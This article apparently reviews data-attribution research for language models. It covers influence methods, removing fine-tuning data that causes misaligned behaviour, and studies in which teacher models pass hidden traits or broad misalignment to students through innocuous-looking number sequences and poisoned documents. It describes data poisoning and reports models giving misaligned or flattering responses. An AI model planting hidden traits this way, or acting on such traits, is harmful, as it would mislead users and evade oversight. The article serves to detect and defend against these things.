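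On average, text about literature had a positive influence on SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, but a negative influence on three other benchmarks of science questions and academic knowledge. Removing it to improve those three could therefore make the model worse at social reasoning. The most helpful group for SocialIQA was customer-support text about literature, a tiny and odd category, which suggests that some patterns may come from classifier mistakes or a few unusual documents.

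To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues trained the model to forget high-scoring documents and compared the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly did more damage for SocialIQA. The evidence of greater damage was weak for science and technology knowledge and not significant for social-science knowledge. On ARC-Challenge, the remaining benchmark, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Forgetting is also only a substitute for retraining the model without the documents.

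*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions, and that the distinctive use of these methods is explanation. Group scores suit these decisions because a team can use them to choose how much of each kind of text to include, but they can't identify the bad documents within a group.

Document scores can be more stable between training runs when the dataset is small and the behaviour is specific. *Small edits, large models* (2026) used MAGIC to score 236 training documents, including Wikipedia edits by animal-welfare advocates, on 80 questions about animal welfare. The advocates' edits filled the top ten places in all five training runs, although their order changed. Lee and colleagues found almost no agreement between runs when they scored pretraining text.

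### When deleting the data changes nothing

Rosser and Lee tested whether removing the fine-tuning data ranked as most responsible for an unwanted behaviour would remove that behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause broader harmful behaviour, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. For each method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest and retrained the model. The activation method compares changes in the model's internal signals, and the probe is a simple classifier trained on those signals. The judge is another language model, Gemini Flash 3, which scores each document.

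| Method | Financial examples among the 6,000 removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | none | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

EK-FAC used the most GPU-hours of the methods tested but did only slightly better than removing documents at random, while a language model that read the documents solved the problem. The test favoured the language model because risky financial advice looks very different from ordinary conversation.

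Rosser and Lee fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents and tried to remove more ordinary habits, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an argument or telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these habits, removing the top 10% of documents chosen by any method, even the judge, worked no better than removing 10% at random. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not stop the model from using them. Refusing harmful requests was the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced.

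They suspect that the model learned most of these behaviours earlier in training, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring them out. Training on coding problems alone produced all the behaviours except refusal, though some were weaker. If this explanation is right, even a perfect ranking of the fine-tuning data would not help, because no small set of documents in it is responsible. *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* lists a similar hypothesis, that the model infers from the examples left after filtering what kind of assistant it is supposed to be.

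Using the loss for a particular response as the surrogate may also be part of the problem. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that cause harmful behaviour, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. They measured influence on an internal representation of the unwanted trait instead of on that loss. On all four datasets, filtering with these scores changed the behaviour more than filtering with standard influence functions. In one example, the standard scores pointed to generic concepts from the query, such as legal terms and tax relief, that were unrelated to the trait. Approximations that needed less computation often did about as well as influence functions.

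### Harmful data that looks normal

A judge that reads documents can only find harm that is visible in the text. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that some harm is not visible. A "teacher" model with a trait such as a preference for owls or broad misalignment produced only sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers acquired the trait.

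*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied how to trace such traits. It used Phantom Transfer, a collection of responses from a teacher model with a hidden preference and matching responses from a clean teacher. One of its methods, GradDiff, identified the hidden trait without supervision.

The available removal figures come from a summary credited to an AI model, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), so they deserve some caution. The hidden preferences were for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin and the United Kingdom, and the student model was Gemma 3 12B. Replacing 1% of the poisoned documents with clean versions reduced how often the student mentioned its preferred subject, as follows:

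| How the replaced documents were chosen | Mention rate |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

SwapMagic is a new variant of MAGIC. Both methods beat the judge by a wide margin here, whereas EK-FAC did worse than the judge on the financial advice. Gradients may be most useful when people and language models can't detect what is wrong with a document. But MAGIC takes a lot of computation, and real datasets don't include a clean version of every poisoned document. Barlark also reports that the researchers call the test unrealistically favourable.

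### How far KNN-Shapley applies

None of the language-model experiments described above included KNN-Shapley. Its tests on text, by Wu and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, used classification tasks such as spam detection, where two similar messages should usually have the same label.

Generated text has no class labels for KNN-Shapley to compare. Two good responses to similar questions rarely use the same words. Even in a multiple-choice test, the answer to one question may be B while the answer to a nearly identical one is A, and KNN-Shapley would count the second example as a bad neighbour although both answers are correct. The method could still be useful for data with a small set of consistent labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", but for open-ended responses someone would have to define what counts as a match.

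In the Qwen3-8B experiments, ranking examples by embedding similarity alone found wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUPRC of 0.100. When Li and colleagues combined similarity with information about how the model's predictions differed from both the training response and the desired behaviour, the AUPRC rose to 0.984 for wrong answers and from 0.102 to 0.509 for mismatched explanations. The information about predictions wasn't enough on its own either.

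The choice of embedding mattered far more here than in Wu and colleagues' comparison of image networks. The combined method's score for wrong answers stayed above 0.97 with features from the model's middle layers but fell to 0.320 with features from the last layer. The method differs from KNN-Shapley because it uses the fine-tuned model's own predictions and doesn't average over subsets. Still, its results suggest that a nearest-neighbour score could work for language models if it compared responses in a better way than checking whether their labels match.
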